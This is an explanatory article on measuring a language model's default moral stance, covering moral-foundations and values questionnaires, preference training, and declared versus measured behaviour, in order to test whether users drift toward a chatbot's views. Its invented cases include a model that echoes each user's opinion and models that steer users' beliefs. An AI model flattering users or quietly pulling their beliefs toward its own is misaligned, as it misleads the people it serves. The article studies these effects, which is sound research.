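# Measuring a Language Model's Default Moral Stance to Test Whether Its Users Drift Toward It

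## What a default moral stance is and why a test for drift needs one

A language model's default moral stance is the set of positions it takes on moral and political questions in ordinary use, when nobody has told it to adopt a view. One reason to measure it is to find out whether people who discuss moral questions with a chatbot move toward its views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of research on chatbot design, reports that popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of weekly users, and most of these people talk to one default character, a friendly and helpful assistant. A small pull in one direction, repeated over that many conversations, could change what a population believes.

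Suppose a thousand people spend three months thinking through their moral views with the same chatbot. Before and after, they rate a few statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the law should allow assisted dying rises from 55 to 61. Agreement that eating meat is acceptable falls from 70 to 65, and agreement that people in rich countries owe much more to distant strangers rises from 40 to 46.

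The averages do not show why they changed. News coverage of a court case about assisted dying may have influenced participants that spring. Some participants may have thought carefully about animals for the first time, and would have reached the same view by writing out their thoughts alone. People who disliked the conversations may have dropped out, so that the second average describes a different group. The chatbot may also have moved participants toward its own stance.

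Suppose someone had measured the chatbot's positions beforehand on the same scale and found 80 for assisted dying, 40 for eating meat and 75 for duties to strangers. All three user averages moved toward these positions. If the chatbot's position on assisted dying had been 30, the same rise from 55 to 61 would have been a move away from it, and the prediction that users drift toward the model would have failed on that item. Knowing the model's position therefore lets us predict the direction of change on each item and check that prediction against the data. It also lets us calculate the movement index, which is the share of the distance to the model's position that users have covered. On assisted dying, they moved 6 of a possible 25 points, or about a quarter of the way.

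Three matches out of three is weak evidence, because averages moving at random would all match one time in eight. With twenty unrelated items, seventeen or more would match by chance only about once in 800 tries. But moral opinions are seldom unrelated. A general liberal turn in a country would move many of them together, and Ghosh and colleagues report that most larger models lean slightly to the left, so the national trend and the model's influence could point the same way. To separate them, the test needs both the model's position and a comparison group that did not use the chatbot.

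Knowing the model's default stance can also reveal drift toward the model that the users' average doesn't show. If half the users start at 20 and half at 80, and the model's default is 50, every user can move ten points toward the model while the average stays at 50.

### How help with reflection can change its outcome

Philosophers call the activity in this example the search for reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls coined. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and adjusts both until they fit. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who accepts that lying is always wrong but judges that a particular lie would not be. That person can abandon the principle, qualify it, or decide that the lie would be wrong after all. According to a Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), the person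 filters their initial moral judgements, proposes principles that account for the remaining ones, and revises one or the other where they conflict. The handout doesn't specify which to revise. According to *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on encyclopedia.com, the person decides case by case, based on what seems most likely to be true after due consideration.

A conversation partner can affect what seems most likely to be true. A model that helps with the lying problem can make the principle look weak by describing a lie that saves a life, or make the judgement look weak by describing what happens to trust when everyone makes exceptions for themselves. Either reply is honest help and can lead to a coherent set of beliefs.

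Rawls's full version of the method, wide reflective equilibrium, gives a helper even more room to influence the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person using it must weigh all the principles to which they might plausibly conform their judgements, along with the philosophical arguments for them. Nobody can weigh them all, so a person or a model has to select some. If a model's selections favour the same side in most conversations, many people will settle on similar views, each believing, with some justification, that they reached them through their own reasoning.

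This problem remains even when the human has the last word, because the model has supplied many of the considerations the user decides on. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that people and AI agents use this method to reflect on values together, with final agreement always resting with the person. OpenAI takes a similar approach in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may raise overlooked considerations and help a user reflect, but should not substitute its own judgement.

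### Where a chat model's defaults come from

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a sermon as easily as a utilitarian tract. It has no settled manner, although the mix of texts makes some continuations more likely than others. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example conversations in which an assistant responds well to requests, and the model then tends to answer questions in the assistant's voice. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

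People make moral choices when they create the materials used to train a language model. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists hand-picked example answers, preference rankings and draft written principles among these human inputs, and treats them as encoded, provisional moral judgements. A rater who prefers an even-handed answer about euthanasia to one that takes a side has made such a judgement, perhaps without noticing.

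Preference training can also turn a mild lean among raters into a nearly uniform habit. In a common form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward score r to the raters' comparisons, so that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward scores r(A) and r(B) differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training pushes the model toward high reward, with a penalty of weight β for departing from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of A against B are the original odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 69, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often now gives A nearly 99% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum and involves far more than two answers, but the calculation shows how users could meet a single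 view in almost every conversation about a question on which 30% of raters disagreed.

A model's answers also depend on its system prompt and on sampling. A system prompt is text that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to set a tone, exclude topics or assign a character. The same model can therefore behave differently in a consumer app and in a researcher's script that has no system prompt. In sampling, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draw favours the likeliest. The same question asked twice may therefore get different answers. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so a model split 51 to 49 between "yes" and "no" will answer "yes" every time.

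### The definition

A language model samples its replies, so even one fixed question has a distribution of answers. That distribution changes with the wording, system prompt, language and earlier turns. The definition of a default moral stance has to account for both facts.

Call any question, statement or dilemma on which both the model and its users can take a position an item, and call everything about how someone puts it to the model the elicitation condition. For item i and condition c, let e(i,c) be the probability that the model engages, meaning that it takes some position and does not refuse or stay neutral. Let p(y | i,c) be the probability that, having engaged, it takes position y. Finally, choose a range of ordinary conditions and give each a weight w(c), with the weights adding up to one. The default moral stance on item i then has two parts, an overall engagement rate and a distribution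 over positions:

E(i) = Σ w(c) e(i,c)

P(y | i) = Σ w(c) e(i,c) p(y | i,c) / E(i)

where both sums run over the conditions in the range.

In a made-up example, users ask the assisted-dying question plainly in 80% of relevant conversations, and the model takes a side in 10% of those. When it does, it is in favour 90% of the time. In the other 20% of conversations, users press for its opinion. It then takes a side 60% of the time, and 70% of those replies are in favour. The engagement rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Among replies that take a side, the share in favour is (0.072 + 0.084)/0.20 = 0.78, which describes the positions users actually receive from the model. An average that ignored engagement would give 0.86, because it would weight plain questions by their 80% share of conversations even though the model rarely takes a side on them.

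Deciding which conditions count as "ordinary" takes judgement. A sensible range would include the product as people use it, with its own system prompt and sampling settings, in the languages and phrasings its users choose. It would exclude requests to play a character. Even whether a model answers at all can vary a good deal within this range. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which Google's early chatbot Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. They also cite work from 2024 in which models strayed from an assigned persona within about eight turns, which is a reason to include long conversations as well as opening questions. Two researchers can reasonably weight these conditions differently and get different stances for the same model, so they should state the weights they used.

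The definition treats each item separately because a single score would lose too much information. In another of the findings Ghosh and colleagues review, the same model could be further to the right on immigration and further to the left on reproductive rights. Some researchers hold that models have no single stance because their answers change so much with how they are asked. An average over conditions can be calculated either way, but when answers differ widely between conditions, it is a poor guide to what any particular user saw, so the result should include the spread as well as the average.

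This definition misses influence from a reply that declines to take a side but still gives one side the better arguments. A scorer who marks such a reply as neutral will record no engagement, even though the reply may influence the user.

### Declared and measured stances

A model's declared stance is its developer's account of how it should behave. Its measured stance is how it behaves under ordinary conditions, and only this behavior can influence users.

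OpenAI's Model Spec shows how much the two can differ. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announced the current edition, reorganised around five values that include honesty and transparency, and human agency. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers may explicitly ask it to take a perspective, but it should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The October 2025 edition explained what objectivity meant for moral questions. It directed the model to answer a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal with laws, norms and cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance", and to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong (OpenAI, 2025).

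The 2025 rule prescribes an engagement rate near zero for euthanasia and a rate near one for slavery, with all the probability on "wrong". It doesn't indicate which way the model leans when it does take a side on a contested item, and a test for drift needs that information. The same edition included an example reply to a user who insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, in which the assistant flips an imaginary coin and announces "YES". If a model really behaved this way, a researcher who forced it to answer would record random choices.

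OpenAI's announcement of the new edition of the Spec says its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. An earlier OpenAI post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), gives four reasons for the gap. First, training may lag behind the text, which the company usually writes up to three months ahead of its models. Second, training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text. Third, training cannot cover every situation in real use. Fourth, a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The last two seem the most serious for moral questions. A model could learn to stay neutral on euthanasia and abortion, the obvious topics for training examples, and still tell people freely what they owe to a parent who neglected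 them.

OpenAI released a set of compliance tests, the Model Spec Evals, with that post. They cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of scenarios. Such tests can detect when a model takes sides but should not. A measurement of default stance also has to record which side the model took and how often, over many more moral items than a general compliance suite could include.

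The declared stance is still useful for making predictions. OpenAI uses "defaults" to mean intended starting points that users and developers can override, some more easily than others. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) let contextual cues override guidelines, the weakest level, but only explicit instructions could override user-level defaults. In the March 2026 account, objectivity is a user-level default. So a hint about a user's politics should not change the model's answers on contested questions, and a researcher can test whether it does.

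A model's moral stance is also distinct from its knowledge of morality. A model may correctly describe Kant's view of lying, or the share of a country's adults who accept divorce, but this doesn't determine its answer to a user who wonders whether to lie. A model that scores high on an ethics exam could have almost any moral stance, or none.

A model's default stance also can't be inferred from what it can argue on request. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes models as able to argue consistently from deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, or from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being. OpenAI wants that range, and in its October 2025 rules it told the model to help with arguments from any point on a spectrum of opinion, such as a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. An experiment that assigns a model one side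 can show how persuasive the model is. But if participants move, they move toward the assigned side, so the experiment doesn't show how the same model would have affected them without an assignment.

The opinions of a model's average user are a poor substitute too. Users and model may agree because people choose chatbots they find agreeable, or because the raters who shaped the model resembled its customers. Inferring the model's position from users' later views would be circular, since the test is meant to explain those views. If users already agree with the model at the start, there is also little drift to detect. If users average 62 on an item and the model stands at 63, their average can move only one point before it matches the model's, and ordinary noise in the ratings will hide a shift that small.

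### Three invented models

Extreme cases show whether the definition gives sensible results. The first is a model that refuses every moral question. Its engagement rate is zero, and the formula for its positions divides zero by zero, so the definition correctly assigns it no position on any item. If researchers recorded each refusal as 50, the middle of the scale, users who went from 70 to 60 for their own reasons would seem to be following a model that had given them no view. Forcing the model to choose "yes" or "no" would produce a number, but it would describe replies that users never see. A researcher can still measure whether users change their minds, but not whether they move toward the model's position, because it has none.

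A model that answers every question but takes each side half the time has an average position of 50, the same as a model that always replies that the considerations balance. The two would affect users differently. If a thousand users start at 50 and each hears one answer from the divided model, half might move to 60 and half to 40. The average would stay at 50, but opinion would spread out and nobody would have moved toward 50. The definition therefore keeps the whole distribution instead of reducing it to a mean. The breakdown by condition also matters, because an even split can come from chance in sampling or from wording, as when the model takes one side if the question uses "allow" and the other if it uses "forbid". The overall figures are the same in both cases, but in the second, a user who always phrases the question the same way would hear one consistent view.

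The hardest case is an imaginary model that repeats whatever view the user seems to hold. Real models have some of this tendency, which Ghosh and colleagues trace to training for helpfulness and engagement. They also report that people trust and prefer the more agreeable systems. Across all its users, the imaginary model's answers have the same distribution as the users' own opinions. If those opinions average 62, the model appears to hold a moderate position at 62. But it doesn't draw users toward 62, because it gives each user their own view back, such as an answer of 90 to a user at 90.

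A careless test could still find drift toward 62. Extreme ratings are partly noise, so people who give one tend to give a less extreme rating the next time, and the group would seem to move toward the model. Researchers can't detect this mistake from the average, but they can detect it by looking at each condition separately. When the same question comes with different hints about who is asking, this model's answers follow the hints completely. Its answer to the question with no hint is the only position it gives that did not come from the user.

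## Moral and political profiles from questionnaires

Many researchers measure a model's moral stance with questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people. A program can ask a model hundreds of questions in minutes, and human scores are already available for comparison. The result is usually a profile, a few summary scores such as 3.4 for care and 2.4 for loyalty. A test for drift requires the model's position on each item that users answer, so a profile helps only if it predicts those positions.

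### From questions to scores

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a 30-question moral survey to GPT-3 and PaLM, early models from OpenAI and Google. They put each question in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The prompt described the task, listed the permitted ratings from 0 to 5 and included an example with a rating filled in. Because a model might copy that rating, they varied it. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They then calculated a score for each scale using the survey's scoring key, which lists the questions in each scale.

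Later studies change some of these steps. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked models to rate how wrong an action was, from 0 to 4. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. If a model gives "very wrong" (3) a probability of 0.6, "extremely wrong" (4) 0.3 and "somewhat wrong" (2) 0.1, its score is (3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.1) = 3.2, whereas the most likely answer alone would give 3. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers.

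The table shows a small invented questionnaire. A model rates each statement five times, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Scale | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors should relieve a dying patient's pain even if this shortens life | Care | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 4.8 |
| People who have other food should not eat animals | Care | 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2.0 |
| People should help relatives before strangers in greater need | Loyalty | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
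| Employees should not criticise their company in front of its rivals | Loyalty | 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.6 |

The care score is the average of 4.8 and 2.0, which is 3.4, and the loyalty score is the average of 1.2 and 3.6, which is 2.4. Using the most common answers instead would give 3.5 and 2.5. Some researchers centre the scores to correct for respondents who agree with everything. They subtract the respondent's overall average, here 2.9, which leaves +0.5 for care and −0.5 for loyalty. Centred scores show which values a respondent rates above others, but not where the ratings fall on the original scale, so a model that rated every statement one point lower would have the same centred profile.

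Most of these studies use forced choice. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, told models not to explain, apologise or add disclaimers, and banned words such as "cannot", "unable" and "however". Rules like these produce a full set of ratings but prevent the refusals and neutral replies needed to calculate an engagement rate.

### What the main questionnaires measure

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, explains moral disagreement by how much weight people give to a few basic concerns. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (called sanctity in some versions). For each concern, respondents rate the relevance of three considerations to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, and their agreement with three moral statements. American liberals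 tend to score higher on care and fairness than on the rest, while conservatives weight all five more evenly. Researchers still give this five-concern version to recent models, as in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes frontier models with no assigned character.

Critics argued that the questionnaire worked poorly outside Western, educated populations and treated fairness too simply. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a second version with 36 new statements and tested it in 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality, the belief that people should have equal opportunities and resources, and proportionality, the belief that rewards should match contributions. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5.

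In a related instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, respondents rate how wrong specific behaviors are, such as an employee joking with competitors about the company's bad year. Each behavior mainly violates one moral foundation.

Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures what people consider important in life. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The 40-item version covers ten values, including benevolence (concern for people close to you), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), security and power. One benevolence item, reproduced in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), describes a person to whom "being honest is very important". A longer revision has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrower values. Researchers normally centre the scores.

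The Political Compass Test has 62 statements on economic, political and cultural issues. It combines the answers into two coordinates, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons but accepts that its fixed answers miss much of what a model would write in open-ended replies.

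Opinion surveys allow a comparison question by question. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in cross-national surveys, as Aksoy reports. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of answer shares differ. If P is the human shares, Q the model's and M their average, the distance is

√[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)],

where the sums run over the answer options. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If people split evenly between "yes" and "no" and a model always answers "yes", the distance is about 0.56. A model that always answers "no" is exactly as far away. A researcher testing for drift would therefore have to keep the answer shares themselves, because the distance gives no direction.

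### Profiles of models before 2025

The early results look odd today. Abdulhai and colleagues summed the differences between each model's five foundation scores and the average scores of various human groups. DaVinci2's default answers differed from those of conservative internet users by a total of 1.23 points and from those of liberals by 4.03. (DaVinci2 is a version of GPT-3.) PaLM was closest to conservative Koreans. These results may have little to do with politics, because DaVinci2 gave the five foundations fairly similar weights, as conservatives do, and any model that gave nearly the same rating to every question would also tend to look conservative by this method.

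Aksoy gave the second version of the questionnaire to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, 100 times per language. Aksoy split the languages into two groups, one with English, French, Spanish and Russian and the other with Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. In both groups, all four models scored highest on care and lowest on equality. In the first group, GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.59 on equality and 4.00 on proportionality. Combining equality and proportionality into a single fairness score would have hidden this difference, which separates two opposing views about pay and taxes.

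Language affected some models' scores more than others'. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.23 on proportionality in the first language group and 3.30 in the second, while GPT-4o-mini's averages were almost equal. Aksoy concluded that the models did not simply apply English moral norms in every language. The comparison can't show whether the differences came from moral content in the training text or from the models' uneven skill in the languages.

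Models often ranked values as people do. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item values questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models under several prompts. In many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human order was above 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. Benevolence generally ranked near the top and power near the bottom. But GPT-4's agreement with the human order was weakest, with a very low correlation, under a plain prompt, which was the condition closest to its default.

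### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent questionnaire studies find that models show the pattern that moral foundations theory associates with liberals. Kirgis gave 116 vignettes to 21 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their ratings with those of a US sample. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious, with the largest gap on loyalty. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis suggests that many loyalty vignettes may conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, the models' low loyalty ratings partly reflect a preference for honesty.

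Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found low loyalty ratings too. They gave 90 vignettes five times to GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and a Mistral model. On a scale from 0 to 4, violations of fairness averaged 2.86 and violations of loyalty 1.50. Overall severity ranged from 2.10 for Gemini to 2.69 for DeepSeek.

Political Compass results are similar. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will express, placed most default positions in the left-liberal quadrant. On an economic axis from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Llama 3 scored −4.6 and Llama 4 scored −6.4, and newer models from most developers were further left than older ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found a left-libertarian lean, mainly among larger, instruction-tuned models. It varied the order of the answer options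 so that a model choosing by position would score near the centre. A score near zero can therefore mean either moderate views or answers that have little to do with the statements. The study describes the lean as a tendency among models that engage reliably with the statements, not as proof of a stable ideology.

The lean also appears in other languages, but its size varies. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found liberal answers across models and languages, particularly in English. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models answering the Moral Foundations Questionnaire scored relatively high on sanctity in Hindi and low on loyalty in Russian. The Hindi and Russian results are provisional because they come from an earlier set of languages than the rest of the study.

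Even the top value in a profile can depend on the choice of scenarios. *STONIC* (2026) scored Schwartz values in models' responses to several collections of scenarios. Benevolence came first in one collection, conformity in another and security in two more. Universalism ranked ninth of ten in one overall profile, mainly because the scenarios seldom involved it. The scoring system detected it in 4.5% of cases, and in those cases the models supported it more strongly than they supported top-ranked benevolence.

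*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference, made models choose between values directly. It used a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns of fixed size, so they cannot put everything at the top. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with only eight places in each extreme column. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program then placed the statements in matching columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 240 sorts in all.

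The human participants' sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. No model matched any of them well. When Zheng and colleagues compared each model's average sort at each temperature with the human viewpoint it most resembled, the median correlation was only 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Some models were still very consistent across repeated sorts. Two Qwen3 models produced identical sorts every time, while GPT-5.1's correlated with one another at only about 0.47.

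The study's main measures of similarity are harder to interpret. They compare how statements group together across people with how they group across repeated runs of one model. A model's groupings come from random variation between runs, so researchers can't calculate them when the runs are identical. The average sort is more relevant to a default stance, but it was sensitive to wording. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature. They ran each wording only three times, but GPT-5.1's repeated sorts agreed closely enough that averages of three should correlate at about 0.7 if wording made no difference. GPT-5.1's weak match to people is therefore poor evidence about its values, because its average sorts under the two wordings matched each other no better.

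### When answers are evidence of a trait

Psychologists treat a person's questionnaire score as a measure of a trait because they have tested the questionnaire on people. They have found that answers to questions about the same value tend to agree, scores for related values rise and fall together, and the scores help predict behaviour. A model may produce similar answers for other reasons, so researchers have to repeat these tests on models.

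Repeatability is the easiest to check. Oliver and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between vignettes rather than between runs. On this measure, where 1 is perfect repeatability, the chatbots scored from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. On loyalty vignettes alone, Gemini scored 0.05. That score exaggerates the instability, since a model that rates all loyalty vignettes similarly will score low even if each rating changes little between runs. But the researchers also told the chatbots in the prompt that their answers should reflect consistent moral patterns, which may have made the ratings more repeatable than usual.

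A questionnaire can get repeatable answers from a model and still fail to measure its values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether questionnaire scores match what models are likely to write. The researchers gave eight open models two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, along with personality questionnaires. On the 40-item version, the value each item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 23% when the researchers assigned items to values at random. By the standard used for people, the models seemed to have coherent values.

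Song and colleagues then used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had filled in a values questionnaire and rated how well the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if people who scored high on that value tended to identify with it. For each model, the researchers calculated

score(v) = average over requests s of [average of log P(r | s) over replies r that express v],

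where P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write reply r to request s. A value scores high if the model is relatively likely to write replies that express it.

The two questionnaire versions ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the 40-item ranking and the ranking from replies was only 0.31. In the replies, items for the same value no longer grouped together more than chance would produce. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they identified with. Power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire for all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower, but most other values showed no common pattern across models. A researcher therefore can't correct questionnaire profiles by making the same adjustment for every model.

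One explanation is that models recognise what a question is about. Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether an item measured a given value. The models did well on the 40-item questionnaire, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.69 out of 1, but scored 0.09 on the realistic replies. A model that recognises questions about benevolence can give the approved answer each time, so its answers will be consistent even if benevolence doesn't affect its advice.

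To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the items to make their subjects less obvious. The share of variation explained by the intended value fell from 53% to 43% on the values questionnaire, though in only five of eight models, and from 49% to 24% on the personality questionnaire. They also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into an assistant. Tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% on the original value items but made almost no difference on the rewritten ones, so it seems to strengthen a model's response to recognisable value questions in particular.

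The probability method also has weaknesses. A reply's probability depends on its length and phrasing as well as its values, although the gap between the two methods remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Five prepared replies also can't represent everything a model might write. Still, of the studies described here, this one comes closest to comparing questionnaire scores with ordinary replies, and it found poor agreement between them. That is a strong reason not to use a questionnaire profile as a substitute for measuring the positions users see in a model's replies.

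Another test checks whether scores for different values are related as they are in people. Someone who prizes independence, for example, usually values novelty and cares less about conformity. Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Rozen and colleagues ran their questionnaire 300 times with each prompt and compared the resulting arrangement of values with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. With a plain prompt at temperature zero, the mismatch was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Gemini Pro, where 0 is a perfect fit. It fell to 0.23 and 0.11 when the prompt told the models to answer as a person with a particular value.

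The models could therefore reproduce the human pattern, but only when a prompt supplied a value to start from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding that models' answers vary less than people's and that the expected links between moral concepts are weak.

The missing pattern is less of a problem for measuring a default stance than it may seem. Correlations between values depend on differences between respondents, and 300 runs of one model don't differ from each other as 300 people do. A model that gave the same answers every time would show no correlations, but its positions would be clear. A bigger concern is that models given the plain prompt sometimes answered questions about the same value inconsistently. When that happens, the average for the value doesn't indicate the answer to any one question.

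### Whether models rank moral values

If a model judges harm to be worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should also judge harm to be worse than disrespect. This property, called transitivity, is necessary for putting moral violations in a single order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices are transitive, using answers they collected between January and April 2026.

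The researchers used vignettes about seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. At each of six levels of severity, they paired a violation of each principle with a violation of every other, making 21 pairs, and asked which was morally worse. They then repeated each question with the two situations in reverse order, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. The five models, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, produced 60 sets in total. With reasoning switched off, the researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, rather than sampling answers.

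The weakest standard required one ranking of the seven principles to predict the favoured option in every pair, however slight the preference, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. Only eight met a stricter standard, under which the model had to favour the predicted option with a probability of at least 0.9. Thirteen met a further standard that allowed a model to switch between several rankings, as if it drew one at random for each choice. This standard still rules out some patterns. For example, if a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking it draws must treat A as worse than C, so it can't pick each of A and C half the time. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weakest standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 0.9 standard in six.

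Thirty-six consistent rankings out of 60 sets is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, while 21 two-way choices have 2,097,152 possible outcomes, so coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 sets. The models' choices had some structure, but much of it depended on presentation. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from worst to second from last. A strong preference for the first or second option could cause a reversal like this without any change in moral judgement.

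Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In one set, a model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.4, so its preferences form a cycle. In another set, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and the cycle runs the other way. Averaging the two sets gives 0.65 for all three pairs, which implies the order A, B, C, even though neither set has that order.

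If users might describe the same two cases in either order, averaging over the orders gives a fair estimate of what the model tells them as a group. But a ranking of care against loyalty averages over six different pairs of cases, and it may not hold for any of them. People also rated the physical-care vignettes as more serious than the loyalty vignettes in every set, so the average ranking may partly reflect how bad the particular acts were.

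### What an average over items hides

A foundation score is also a poor guide to a model's position on an issue, because the same concern can support opposite sides. Two people could both score 5 on care and disagree about assisted dying, one supporting it out of care for patients in pain and the other opposing it out of care for patients who feel pressure to die. The Political Compass has a similar limitation, since two models can have the same economic coordinate even if one is further left on taxes and the other is further left on trade.

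In the invented questionnaire above, the model's care score was 3.4, but its positions were 4.8 on relieving a dying patient's pain and 2.0 on not eating animals. Suppose users start at 3.8 on the first statement and 3.0 on the second, and later average 4.2 and 2.6. On each statement, they have closed 0.4 points of a 1.0-point gap with the model, so the movement index is 40% for both. If a researcher instead used the care score of 3.4 as the model's position on both statements, the index would be −100% for each, and users would seem to have moved away from the model. The researcher could avoid this error by using the model's ratings of the individual statements, which were in the data before they were averaged.

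## How question wording and answer format change the result

Recording a model's position on each statement avoids the errors of a summary score, but the position can still depend on how the researcher asks. A model may agree with a statement when it has to choose an answer from a list, then argue against it in an essay. In a test for drift, such a change can reverse the direction in which users are predicted to move.

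### The Political Compass with and without forced answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested how much results on the Political Compass Test depend on how the questions are asked. They found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option. Only three checked whether changing the prompts changed the results.

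The researchers gave the test's 62 statements to ten models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They set the temperature to zero so that differences would come from the prompts, not from sampling. When they listed the four options without telling the models to choose one, even the most compliant model gave a valid answer to only 76% of the statements. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one.

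They then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, yet only six replies were refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Those 22 might well have influenced a user, but a questionnaire would count them as missing data.

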